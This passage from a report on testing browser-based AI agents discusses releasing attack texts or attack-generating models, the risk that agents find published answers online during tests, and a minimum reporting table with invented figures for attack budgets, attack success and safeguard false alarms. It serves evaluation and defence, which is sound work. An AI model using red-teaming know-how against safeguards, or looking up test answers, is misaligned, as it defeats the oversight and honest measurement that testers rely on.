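If researchers keep the exact texts of their attacks secret, nobody can repeat the test, but if they release them, developers can train on them. Saban recommends releasing either the texts or the model that generates them. The generating model should stay useful for longer, because it can produce new attacks on each new target. Even then, an exact repetition may be impossible because the tested models can be retired. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison with earlier papers, but Anthropic retired it first.

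Published answers to ordinary tasks create a similar problem. Dong and colleagues warn that these answers can end up in a model's training data, and that an agent with web access may find them during the test. Testers can block outside sites when the task doesn't need them, and otherwise record every page the agent opens.

### A minimum report

The table shows what a report on a browser agent should contain at a minimum, with invented entries.

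| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact model version and reasoning setting; hybrid harness, version 2.4; all safeguards on; tested 2–6 November 2026 from a US address |
| Tasks | 300 tasks on 60 frozen sites, version 1.3; four other tasks dropped as impossible, listed with reasons |
| Runs per task | Three; average success 62%, plus or minus 5 points; all three runs succeeded on 49% of tasks |
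| Step limit | 100 steps; 7% of runs reached it |
| Grader error | People regraded 100 passes and 100 failures; 3 of the passes and 9 of the failures were wrong |
| Attacker budget | 100 scenarios not used in training; ten attempts at each; the attacker saw the agent's actions and every alarm |
| Attack results | At least one attempt succeeded in 4 scenarios (95% interval 1–10%); the agent completed 55% of users' tasks while under attack |
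| False alarms | Safeguards interrupted 18 of the 900 runs without an attack (2%) |

Researchers who test agents on live sites should also report how many runs were blocked by a CAPTCHA or an outage, and whether they counted those runs as failures. Where privacy allows, they should publish the full record of each run, including the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their model graders found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.
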